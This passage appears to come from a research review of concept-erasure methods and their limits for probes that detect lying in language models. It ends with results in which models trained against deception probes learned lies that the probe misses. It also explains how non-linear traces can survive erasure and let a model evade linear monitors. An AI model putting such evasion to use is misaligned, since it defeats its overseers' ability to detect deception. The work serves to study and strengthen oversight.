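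As in the earlier example with c and k, the model may store the answer y twice. Suppose the activation is h = (y, y) and the probe reads only the first number. Ablating the probe's direction gives (0, y), and a refitted probe reads y from the second number. The model's behaviour breaks down if the later layers use the first number and doesn't change if they use the second. Since y is still present in both cases, Jiang concludes that the size of the effect doesn't show whether the model depends on y. A large effect does show that the model was using the probe's direction.

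### Removing directions until probes fail

Testing whether a model needs some information requires making that information unavailable. The classic method is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*:

1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the concept.
2. Remove the component of every activation that lies along the probe's direction.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and remove its direction too.
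4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so with two classes, k rounds remove a subspace of k dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds.

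Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, on the formal tasks and then used the same procedure on them. Jiang then ran the models with the whole subspace removed. The table shows the loss as a share of each model's original above-chance accuracy. For example, if guessing gives 50%, a fall from 100% to 60% is a loss of 0.8.

| Task and model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Loss from erasure | Loss from removing as many random directions |
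|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Brackets, Pythia | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets, Mamba | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The parity results reverse the earlier conclusion. Ablating a single direction had lowered Pythia's score on this task by at most 3.6 percentage points at any layer Jiang chose. Removing the larger subspace eliminated most of Pythia's ability to do the task, although the size of the drop varied widely between training runs.

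The bracket results are harder to interpret. The procedure removed 256 of the 768 dimensions, and removing a random third of a layer already did serious damage to Pythia. The erasure was also incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, so a probe could usually still recover some information. Jiang therefore treats the losses as a lower bound on the damage from complete erasure. This assumes that the removed directions carried nothing else the task needed. Removing random directions can't test that assumption, because they are no more likely than any others to contain a correlated feature.

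### Amnesic probing

Erasing a property and then watching the model's behaviour is called amnesic probing, after the paper in which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed it. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and asked which grammatical properties it uses. They applied iterative nullspace projection to the activations just before the word-prediction layer, then let that layer make its predictions. Without any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. (The figure is high because in this version of the test the model could see the word it had to predict.)

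| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasure | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage done by erasing the property. For example, a probe could detect the start of a phrase quite well, but erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and kept that information in later layers without using it again.

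The last row shows the method's limits, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions destroys nearly everything, whether or not the removed directions relate to grammar. Elazar and colleagues therefore added another control, in which they supplied the correct label as an extra input after the erasure and retrained only the final prediction layer. For part of speech, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the missing label could account for the damage. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, which means the erasure had also removed other useful information.

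A similar control would be useful for studying deception. If erasing the deception subspace made a model honest, a researcher could restore only the information about whether the answer should be deceptive and check whether the model lied again.

### Erasing a concept in one step

Iterative projection often removes more than necessary, because a probe's direction is usually not the best direction to remove. Suppose y is 1 for lies and −1 for honest answers, n is an unrelated number that averages 0, and the activation is (y + n, n). Subtracting the second number from the first gives y exactly, so the best probe has the direction (1, −1).

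When n is 3, a lie has the activation (4, 3) and an honest answer has (2, 3). Ablating along (1, −1) turns these into (3.5, 3.5) and (2.5, 2.5). Lies still have higher values on average, so a refitted probe does better than guessing. The new probe's direction is (1, 1), and ablating along that as well leaves (0, 0) for every input, which removes the remaining information about lying and also removes n.

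A better choice is the difference between the class averages. Lies average (1, 0) and honest answers average (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). Removing that direction turns both activations into (0, 3), which leaves no trace of y. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah et al., 2022) tested this method, called mean projection, on gender in word vectors. One projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and random words kept more of their original neighbours.

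In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) define linear guardedness as the condition that no linear probe achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as the logistic loss. They prove that this condition holds exactly when every class has the same average activation.

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a probe's average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at its average score for that class. That average score is w · μ + b, where μ is the class's average activation. If both classes have the same μ, they have the same average score, so no probe can have a lower loss than a constant guess of its average score.

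In the other direction, suppose that the averages μ₁ (lies) and μ₀ (honest answers) differ. Start from the best constant guess, which has w = 0 and gives every example the probability p, the share of lies in the data. The gradient of the average logistic loss with respect to w is then

−p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

This isn't zero, so a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ gives a probe with lower loss than the constant guess. Linear guardedness therefore requires μ₁ = μ₀.

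Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. Its formula is

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all activations. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part of the whitened activation that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from the original activation.

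With two classes it has a simpler form. If δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, which must be invertible here, then

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE moves each activation along δ, the difference of averages, by an amount that depends on Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that best separates the classes. In the example, δ is (2, 0), Σ⁻¹δ points along (1, −1), and the fraction of δ to remove is y/2, so LEACE subtracts (y, 0). The lie (4, 3) and the honest answer (2, 3) both become (3, 3). LEACE keeps n in both numbers, whereas mean projection erased it from the first along with y.

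LEACE also leaves the average activation unchanged, so it avoids setting a component to 0 when the model never produces that value. Later layers can still recompute the concept from other information, so Belrose and colleagues also propose concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at each layer in turn.

### How many directions a concept takes

In the example, iterative projection needed two rounds for the activation (y + n, n). It would have needed only one for (y, n), even though the two activations contain the same information. Subtracting the second number from the first turns (y + n, n) into (y, n), and adding it back reverses the change.

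Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this observation in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. For activations of the form (z + an, n), where z is normally distributed and y is now the sign of z, the iterative method removes one direction if a is 0 and two otherwise, although removing one well-chosen direction is always enough. In a simulation with eight coordinates and a concept that needed two directions, the method removed two when the coordinates were only rotated, but all eight for each of 200 changes of coordinates that also stretched the space.

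The number of erasure rounds is therefore a poor measure of how widely a model spreads a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues wrote that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions in word vectors. Jiang suggests that wider networks store the answer more redundantly, based on the larger number of directions that had to be removed. Either claim may be true, but the count alone can't establish it. The behavioural results still hold for the specific subspaces the researchers removed.

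Jin and colleagues also point out that a logistic probe learns nothing if it is trained on the same sample used to fit mean projection or LEACE, because both methods make the class averages equal in that sample. The averages may still differ in new data, so the researchers fit the eraser on one set of examples, train the new probe on another, and evaluate it on a third.

### What linear erasure leaves

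Features can have the same averages across classes and still differ in how they combine or how much they vary. A nonlinear probe can use either difference to detect a concept that no linear probe can detect.

Suppose that a model represents two facts about a statement. The number a is 1 if the model represents the statement as true and −1 if it represents it as false, and b is 1 if the model affirms the statement and −1 if it denies it. The product z = a · b is then 1 for an honest answer and −1 for a lie. If a and b are independent and each value is equally common, the four cases are:

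| a | b | z | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Affirms something true |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Denies something false |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Denies something true |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Affirms something false |

Both classes have the average (0, 0), so the activations are already linearly guarded and LEACE would leave them unchanged. Every linear score has an AUROC of 0.5, but multiplying a by b identifies every lie. A neural network can also identify every lie without multiplying, because |a + b| is 2 for honest answers and 0 for lies. Two units of the most common kind, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can compute that absolute value.

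Whether these activations are guarded depends on the definition. A linear rule that calls an answer honest only when a + b is greater than 1 gets three of the four cases right, while a constant guess gets two. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness by accuracy, so the activations are not guarded under their definition. They are guarded under the definition in *LEACE*, because no linear probe improves on a constant guess in logistic loss or any other convex loss.

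Differences in spread can also reveal a concept. Suppose that a feature x follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 in both classes, but has a standard deviation of 1 for honest answers and 3 for lies. Large values in either direction then suggest a lie. The two densities are equal where

x²/2 · (1 − 1/9) = ln 3

which gives |x| ≈ 1.57. If the classes are equally common, a detector that flags everything beyond that threshold catches about 60% of the lies and clears about 88% of the honest answers, for an accuracy of 74%. No other detector could do better from x alone. The best linear cut-off, which flags large values on only one side, reaches about 62%, and the AUROC of any linear score is again 0.5.

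In the experiment on word vectors, 35 rounds of erasure reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%. Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a small neural network with one hidden layer on the same erased vectors, and it predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. They had expected this, since the method is designed to protect only against linear classifiers.

A language model might itself use information that erasure leaves behind. In one of Jiang's small Mamba models, removing 23 directions lowered a refitted parity probe's score to 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, but the model solved the task as well as before. It may have been using a non-linear encoding of parity. This was a single training run, and Jiang did not report fitting a non-linear probe to the erased activations. Before erasure, non-linear probes had improved on linear ones by less than one percentage point at the layers where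 parity was easiest to read. That small gap doesn't rule out a second, non-linear copy of the answer, because the linear probes there were already above 99% and such a copy would have added almost nothing.

### Erasing non-linear information

One way to deal with the non-linear information that is left is to make it linear first. In the example with a and b, adding the product a · b to the activation as a third number would let a linear method find and remove it. Kernel methods do this implicitly for a very large set of such combinations, but choosing the set is difficult. Jiang cites a 2022 study by Ravfogel and others that used kernels to block one kind of non-linear probe and found that this didn't block another kind.

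More recent methods train a neural network to do the erasing. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an encoder that turns each activation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder that reconstructs the activation from the code and the concept label. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ · dependence between code and concept

The decoder receives the label separately, so the code doesn't need to contain it, and the second term penalises the code if it does. The reconstruction error pushes the code to keep everything else. Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is statistically independent of the concept, then no probe of any kind can recover the concept from the code and nothing else has been lost. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else the activation represents.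 It doesn't show that training will achieve perfect reconstruction or make the code independent of the concept.

In practice the method comes close. Simai and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. They also erased dialect, a proxy for race, from its representations of tweets in two datasets. They then trained several kinds of probe on the resulting representations. The table shows how often each probe identified the erased concept.

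| Probe | Gender, biographies | Dialect, first set of tweets | Dialect, second set of tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger class | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

Erasure moderately reduced how well probes could identify a person's profession, from about 81% accuracy on the original representations to 73 to 75% on the codes. More gender information remained for some models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the methods were compared at a gender accuracy of about 63%, more than nine points above what always guessing the majority gender would achieve.

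No kind of probe was the strongest on every dataset. On the first set of tweets, the neural network beat the majority guess by 2.8 percentage points and the nearest-neighbour method beat it by 7.2, so using only the network would have underestimated the leak by more than half. On the second set of tweets, the network did better than the nearest-neighbour method, which did worse than guessing.

A successful probe proves that information remains, but a failed one shows only that this kind of probe, with this much training data, did not find any. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this with an older steering method that adjusts the averages and covariances of a language model's activations to make toxic text look like harmless text. Newly trained probes identified toxic prompts 86.8% of the time from the original activations, 71.3% from the adjusted ones, and 84.9% after the adjustment was reversed.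 A reversible transformation can't destroy information, so the probes at 71.3% must have missed information that was there.

Simai and colleagues also tested directly whether the codes were independent of dialect, using 20 separate samples from each of the two sets of tweets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected dependence. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of the 20 samples from one set and 10 of the 20 from the other. The codes contained traces of dialect that were too weak for the test to detect in the smaller samples.

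Erasure would be sufficient if it prevented every computation the model can perform from recovering the concept. Belrose and colleagues make the general point that if no probe in some family can predict a concept, the model can't use it either, as long as the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes roughly meet this condition just before the model's output, where little computation remains. They are much less likely to meet it in the middle layers, where most deception probes read and dozens of non-linear layers may still follow.

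### Removing more than the concept

Erasing all the information about one concept can also remove information about another. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, describe a toy language with two verbs, in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "goes" only in the singular. One coordinate of the activation stores whether the verb is singular or plural, and the other stores which verb it is. Deleting the first coordinate removes what the model uses to choose the verb's form. But the second still identifies the verb, which is enough to tell whether it is singular or plural, so by the usual measure no information about number has been removed. Removing all of it would mean deleting both coordinates, and the model could then no longer distinguish the two verbs.

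If every lie in a deception dataset comes from role-play, an erasure that defeated all probes would have to remove the role-play information too. If the model then stopped lying, nobody could tell whether this was because it had lost the information about deception or the information about role-play. Deleting a probe's direction can also damage a correlated feature, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of gender and profession.

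Guerner and colleagues avoid the problem by breaking the correlation before they measure anything. They combine the concept part of one activation with the remaining part of another, taken from unrelated text, and observe which words the model then predicts. They used this to assess LEACE on GPT-2 and Llama 2, with concepts such as grammatical number and the sentiment of restaurant reviews. On average, erasure removed 64% of the information about the concept. They could not determine whether the remaining 36% was due to misleading correlations in the data or to non-linear encoding. The single direction that LEACE removed also carried unrelated information equal to 23% of the model's other information about the next word. The results were better for grammatical number in GPT-2, where erasure removed 78% of the concept information and the rest of the activation kept practically all the other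 information.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) call an intervention complete if it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They tested interventions for both in BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, and the property to preserve was the number of the noun nearer the verb. To judge the results, they trained separate probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent.

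| Intervention at the last layer | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE, another linear erasure method | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep, which reverses the property instead of removing it | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Three non-linear methods that reverse the property | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 |

The two erasure methods did little damage to the other noun's number, so the larger problem in this experiment was incomplete erasure. A completeness of 1 would mean that the probe assigned equal probabilities to singular and plural. At 0.33, it still assigned one of them a probability of about 83% on average.

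These figures probably overstate the failure. Canby and colleagues trained their probes on normal activations and did not refit them after the intervention. Erased activations are unlike the ones the probes were trained on, so a probe's confident prediction may not reflect any remaining information. Canby and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the low scores. They also chose settings that compromised between completeness and selectivity, with only eight rounds of iterative projection.

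AlterRep uses the same classifiers as iterative projection but moves each activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. It was completely effective by the same measure and only slightly less selective. Canby and colleagues suggest that the results differ because AlterRep aims for activations that real sentences could produce. Changing a singular subject to a plural one, for example, gives an activation that could come from a sentence with "boys" in place of "boy". Iterative projection tries to remove number altogether, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural.

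## What leftover information means for the argument

Training that pushes a linear detector's AUROC down to 0.5 leaves the activations much as linear erasure would, because the detector's score no longer separates lies from honest answers. Erasure results can therefore suggest what a model might do under such training. Fel and colleagues make the link explicit by treating a projection that removes a direction as the limit of a very strong training penalty.

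The comparison is imperfect. An eraser edits the activations of a model whose weights usually stay fixed, whereas training changes the layers on both sides of the detector, so they can re-encode the information together. LEACE also defeats every linear probe at once, while a frozen detector's failure involves only one direction. And erasing gender from a biography doesn't change the person's gender, but training against a deception detector can stop the model from lying, so that there is no deception left to find.

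In an early online discussion of hidden cognition, one participant first proposed studying this by training a model to refuse a kind of puzzle it could solve, then checking whether a probe could still read the solution from its activations. In a later comment, the same person suggested training against the probe itself and then looking for the solution with deeper probes.

### When training rebuilds what was removed

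Fel and colleagues analyse a two-layer linear model that predicts a target from several features, one of them unwanted. A fixed projection removes the direction that carries the unwanted feature, and training continues. The first layer then starts to write the feature along a new direction, at an initial rate of about

β · ‖Pw‖

Here β is the feature's coefficient in the best linear prediction of the target, and ‖Pw‖ is the length of the part of the output weights that the projection leaves in place. If the feature doesn't help to predict the target, β is 0 and nothing drives the model to rebuild it. This agrees with the premise that training re-encodes what a lie depends on only if some part of the training rewards lying.

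### What surviving information can mean

Suppose that a linear probe fails on some activations but a more powerful probe still identifies the lies. The model may carry the information without using it. It may use the information, or be able to learn to, because its later layers are non-linear too. Or the powerful probe may have rebuilt the concept from other features, much as someone might guess a person's age from their taste in music. Different tests support each explanation:

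| Explanation | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the information | Swap in the leftover part from another input and keep the rest fixed | Behaviour stays the same |
| The model uses it | Make the same swap | Behaviour follows the new value |
| The model could learn to use it | Keep the eraser in place and retrain the later layers | Behaviour that depended on the concept returns |
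| The probe rebuilt it from other features | Test the probe on examples matched on those features | The probe falls to chance |

The swaps are hard to carry out because the researcher must separate the leftover information from everything else in the activation. Non-linear erasers could help, but *MANCE* (2026), a paper on making erasure less damaging, points out that some of their outputs can't be put back into the model because they don't have the same number of entries as the original activation, though a probe can still read them.

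The last explanation is also only partly reassuring, because if a probe can rebuild the concept from other features, later layers might be able to do the same.

Fel and colleagues observed a network learning to use the information that erasure left behind. They trained a small network with one non-linear block before the erased layer and one after it, and refitted the eraser as the weights changed. The best possible accuracy on the task was 0.806 with the unwanted feature and 0.652 without it. They measured the probes by R², the share of a quantity's variation that a probe's predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

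When the eraser was refitted often, linear probes had an R² of at most 0.014, but a non-linear probe reached 0.99. The network's accuracy was still 0.80 just after a fresh erasure, so it was using the feature in a form that linear erasure couldn't remove. When the eraser was refitted rarely, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between refits, and a fresh erasure cut its accuracy to about 0.50.

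A non-linear probe had an R² of 0.98 just after the first erasure, so the non-linear trace was present from the start. With further training, the trace grew stronger and the later block learned to use it. In a version with only a linear readout after the erased layer, a non-linear probe still reached 0.93, but accuracy fell to 0.50. Whether leftover information is usable therefore depends on the layers that follow. These results come from single runs of a toy network.

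A similar trace appeared in DINOv2, a much larger vision model. Fel and colleagues trained it to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which the background always matched the type of bird. While the whole model trained, they used LEACE to erase linear information about the background at an intermediate layer. At that layer, a refitted linear probe for the background had an AUROC of 0.59, while a non-linear probe had one above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

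### A quantity that returned within one layer

Information can return even if no weights change. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical surveys, fixed. They studied how the model helps to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates distance. One useful clue is the galaxy's spatial extent, or how widely its light is spread.

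A linear probe predicted spatial extent from the output of the first of the encoder's 12 blocks with an R² of 0.903. LEACE reduced this R² to 0, but a linear probe refitted after the second block's attention step reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model.

This doesn't have to mean that the activations contained a hidden non-linear code. The model represents each galaxy as 585 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues fitted both the eraser and the probes to the average over those tokens. Linear guardedness is therefore guaranteed only for the average, not for the individual tokens. Suppose e is 1 for an extended galaxy and −1 for a compact one, and that one token holds e while another holds −e. Their average is always 0. But an attention head that gives the first token a weight of 3/4 and the second 1/4 produces e/2, which a linear probe can read.

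Deception probes, such as the Goldowsky-Dill probe, often average over tokens. If training reduces such a probe to chance performance, individual tokens may still carry the information, and the next attention step may combine them in a way that makes the information readable again.

The model depends on spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the R² of the redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556. It is less clear whether the representation that returned after erasure fully replaced the original. At the end of the encoder, a linear probe for redshift had an R² of 0.865 with the eraser in place, 0.918 without it, and 0.908 with a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels. The score may have been lower with the eraser because the returned information was an incomplete substitute, or because the eraser removed other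 information about redshift that was correlated with spatial extent. The shuffled control can't rule out the second possibility, because it doesn't target correlated features. Zhang and colleagues note that they can't tell from their measurements whether the model recomputed the old representation or formed a different one.

### A removed property that a stronger probe recovered

Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, found a case in which a powerful probe produced a misleading result. The models predict properties of molecules, and Steier wanted to know how much their activations reveal about geometry (how the atoms are arranged). Composition (which atoms a molecule contains and in what proportions) predicts many of the same properties, so Steier used linear regression to subtract it from the activations and fitted probes to what remained.

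As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Across six models, linear probes had an R² of about −0.003, as expected if the subtraction had worked. (R² can fall slightly below 0 on new data.) Ensembles of decision trees, which can fit non-linear relationships, had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95.

The subtraction had removed only what a straight line could capture. Suppose that a composition feature x is equally often −2, −1, 1 and 2, and that an activation stores x³. Subtracting the best linear fit leaves x³ − 3.4x, which takes these values:

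| x | What remains |
|---|---|
| −2 | −1.2 |
| −1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | −2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 |

The remaining values are uncorrelated with x, so a linear probe can't predict x from them. A decision tree can still recover x exactly, because each value of x leaves a different number.

Steier calls the trees' scores inflated because using them to measure geometry would count information that came from composition. That makes sense for a study of geometry, for which Steier recommends linear probes. The advice doesn't apply to a developer who wants to know whether a model could still use a concept after erasure, because the trees showed that the information was recoverable, and later non-linear layers might recover it too. However, Steier read the models' final activations and didn't test whether any model used what the trees found.

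Steier also ran a test that rules out reconstruction. It used 38,784 pairs of molecules with the same formula but different structures, which composition can't distinguish. Linear classifiers predicted which molecule in each pair had the larger value of an electronic property. They were right between 66.5% and 94.6% of the time, depending on the model, when they used what remained after the subtraction, compared with 52.5%, close to chance, when they used the composition part. A comparable test for deception would use lies and honest answers that match in topic, instructions and wording, so a probe that only rebuilds deception from those features would fail.

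Such matching is harder when a concept is closely tied to the task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that preserving information about the task may then necessarily preserve some information about the concept.

### A lie as a mismatch

Deception may be particularly hard to detect with linear probes because a lie is a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it asserts. In the earlier example, an answer was a lie whenever a (whether the model represented the statement as true) differed from b (whether it affirmed the statement). This relation is an exclusive-or, which no linear score detects when the four combinations of a and b are equally common.

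This suggests that a linear detector can identify lying only if the model computes the mismatch between what it believes and what it says as a separate quantity, or if the detector uses something correlated with that mismatch. This is an inference from what a lie is, and no experiment described here has established it.

Jayabahu makes a related point about the secret-bit game, where the true bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the user's role, so no linear combination of those two can give the true bit. In the same game, a correlate can stand in for the mismatch between the model's answer and the true bit. If a model lies to every rival and never to an ally, a probe that reads only the user's role detects lies perfectly without comparing the answer with the bit.

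Some evidence suggests that models keep the facts while preparing a false answer. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B under three kinds of instruction, including a deceptive one. Under all three, linear probes could predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". The paper suggests that deception changes which answer the model selects without erasing the facts, but acknowledges that probes can't prove this.

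A model could also lie without representing the mismatch at all. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may find each move by searching, without any internal feature for discovered attacks. They add that if a model has a deception feature, the feature could be causally important or only a "side product" of the deception.

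Let z record whether the answer will be a lie. Whether z is a cause of the lie or merely correlated with it may depend on the order of the computation. Any two of a, b and z determine the third, so a model might settle on lying first and then use z and a to choose its answer, b. A detector that reads z at that point reads a cause. Alternatively, the model might choose its answer for another reason, such as pleasing the user, and z would only record the lie afterward. Swapping the value of z before the model chooses its answer would distinguish these cases. If z is a cause, the swap should reverse what the model asserts about both true and false statements.

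The clearest evidence to refute the inference about linear detectors would be linear probes that detect lies wherever they can read truth and assertion, even though the model never uses the mismatch between the two. The data would have to balance the four combinations of truth and assertion, as well as the likely correlates. Such a result would suggest that networks make the exclusive-or of truth and assertion linearly readable by default, so it wouldn't prevent a linear probe from detecting lies.

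Some evidence supports this. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read the exclusive-or of two features even when the model had no obvious use for it. One commenter suggested that this happens by accident, because the network computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present. Another commenter tried something similar on a different model and read the individual features with more than 90% accuracy, but their exclusive-or with at most 75%. A further comment noted that a model can reach about 75% by computing only "or", which agrees with exclusive-or in three of the four cases.

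Even if these accidental directions are common, they would be a poor basis for training, because they would only correlate with lying, and balancing the data could not separate the two.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares linear probes with one that also uses products of pairs of features, to test whether detecting deception requires interactions between features. If the more complex probe did much better on balanced data, that would support the exclusive-or account. But it wouldn't show that the model compares truth with assertion, since the probe could make that comparison itself by multiplying two numbers it reads from the model. Participants in the online discussion of hidden cognition made the opposite point about hard puzzles, arguing that if a linear probe can read off the solution, the model must have computed nearly all of it.

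Another test is to use separate linear probes for statements that the model represents as true and those it represents as false. In the first group, only denials are lies, so a linear probe that reads b can find them. In the second, only affirmations are lies, and a probe that reads b can find those too. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* fits separate probes within each class of the main task and finds that a concept with little linear leakage overall can still leak within the classes. For deception, this test requires knowing what the model represents as true.

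### Possible evasion and actual evasion

Leftover information shows that evasion is possible in principle, but training may not produce it. The toy network contained a non-linear trace before it had learned to use one. If such traces are common, finding one is weak evidence that a particular model will evade a detector. For a model to do so, some part of its training must also reward lying, and its later layers must learn to use the trace.

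In the toy network, Fel and colleagues found that the non-linear encoding initially grew more slowly than a linear one. They also trained language models to give fewer harmful answers. Afterwards, a non-linear probe's AUROC for harmfulness was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a refitted linear probe's, and the gap was similar in a model trained without a penalty on harm. Those runs therefore gave little evidence that training had moved the information into a non-linear encoding.

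If a detector performs at chance after training, the model may still be lying, using information that the detector can't read. Training may also have changed what the model represents as true. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a model whose rationalisations lack the internal conflict that deception probes rely on. If such a model represents its false statements as true, it is no longer deceiving its users in the sense used here, but they still receive false statements.

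Finding the information again with a new probe doesn't show whether training reduced deception either. Researchers often fit the new probe by running old, labelled responses through the trained model, and a model that has become honest may still distinguish lies from true statements in text it would no longer write. Researchers have to count the lies in the model's new responses to questions where they know what it represents as true, without relying on the detector to identify those lies.

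## What happened when models were trained against detectors

Cundy and Gleave trained models with a procedure called SOLiD, in which a probe helps to label pairs of responses. An undetected lie scores 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. They counted the lies in the trained models' new responses and found that SOLiD could produce either a mostly honest model or one that lied more than 85% of the time.

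In one of the 65,000 examples, a log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently. The truthful response reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

### A probe that helps to label lies

Cundy and Gleave labelled the pairs with probes of varying sensitivity, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the labels by two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is an offline method that makes the preferred response in each existing pair more likely relative to the other, without the model generating any responses during training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is online, the model generates several new responses to each question, a reward model fitted to the labels scores them, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.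 Afterwards, GPT-4o was used to judge whether the trained model's answers to new questions were deceptive, and its judgements matched those of human judges 91% of the time.

With GRPO, the outcome depended sharply on the share of lies the probe caught. When it caught less than about 70 to 75% of them, the model lied in more than 85% of its responses, and the probe used in training missed almost all of those lies. Above 75%, the rate of lying fell from 45% to as low as 7%, according to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary by FAR.AI, the research organisation where Cundy and Gleave did the work. With DPO, the model lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and at most 65% of the time even when the probe caught few lies.

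The GRPO models did more than copy the labels. When the probe caught 57% of lies, an average lie earned

0.57 × (−1) + 0.43 × 2 = 0.29

which is much less than the 1 point for telling the truth. By the formula that turns rewards into labels, the truth would win in about 62% of pairs. But the GRPO model trained on such labels lied in response to 93% of a sample of 100 questions. Lying paid only because the model had learned to tell the kind of lie that the probe misses. DPO gives a model far less opportunity to learn this, since it never tries out its own wording and sees only one pair of responses to each question.

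A model gives up the same 1 point of reward for being honest in every run, but lies that the probe misses are harder to find in some runs than in others. A sensitive probe leaves few of these lies to learn from. Out of 60,000 labelled pairs, a probe that catches 95% of lies misses 3,000, while one that catches 57% misses 25,800. Cundy and Gleave suspect that their honest models stayed honest partly because the reward model didn't learn from the few undetected lies. When they replaced it with a stronger reward model that had learned from the true rewards, the trained models generally lied more at the same detection rate. They also expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so a probe that kept this model honest might not be sensitive enough for a more capable one.

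The other important factor was KL regularisation, a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening this penalty reduced lying from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. The remaining lies may come from the reference model, which Cundy and Gleave had fine-tuned on the preferred responses. At that detection rate, nearly a third of those responses would be lies. Models with very weak regularisation wrote repetitive, formulaic answers, which suggests that the evasive text was unlike what the reference model would normally write. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which used a deception probe in the reward for a coding task, also found that models reliably stayed honest when both the KL penalty and the detector's penalty were high enough.

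Even the deceptive GRPO models did not evade the probe completely. Nearly all their lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught those lies but also raised more false alarms.

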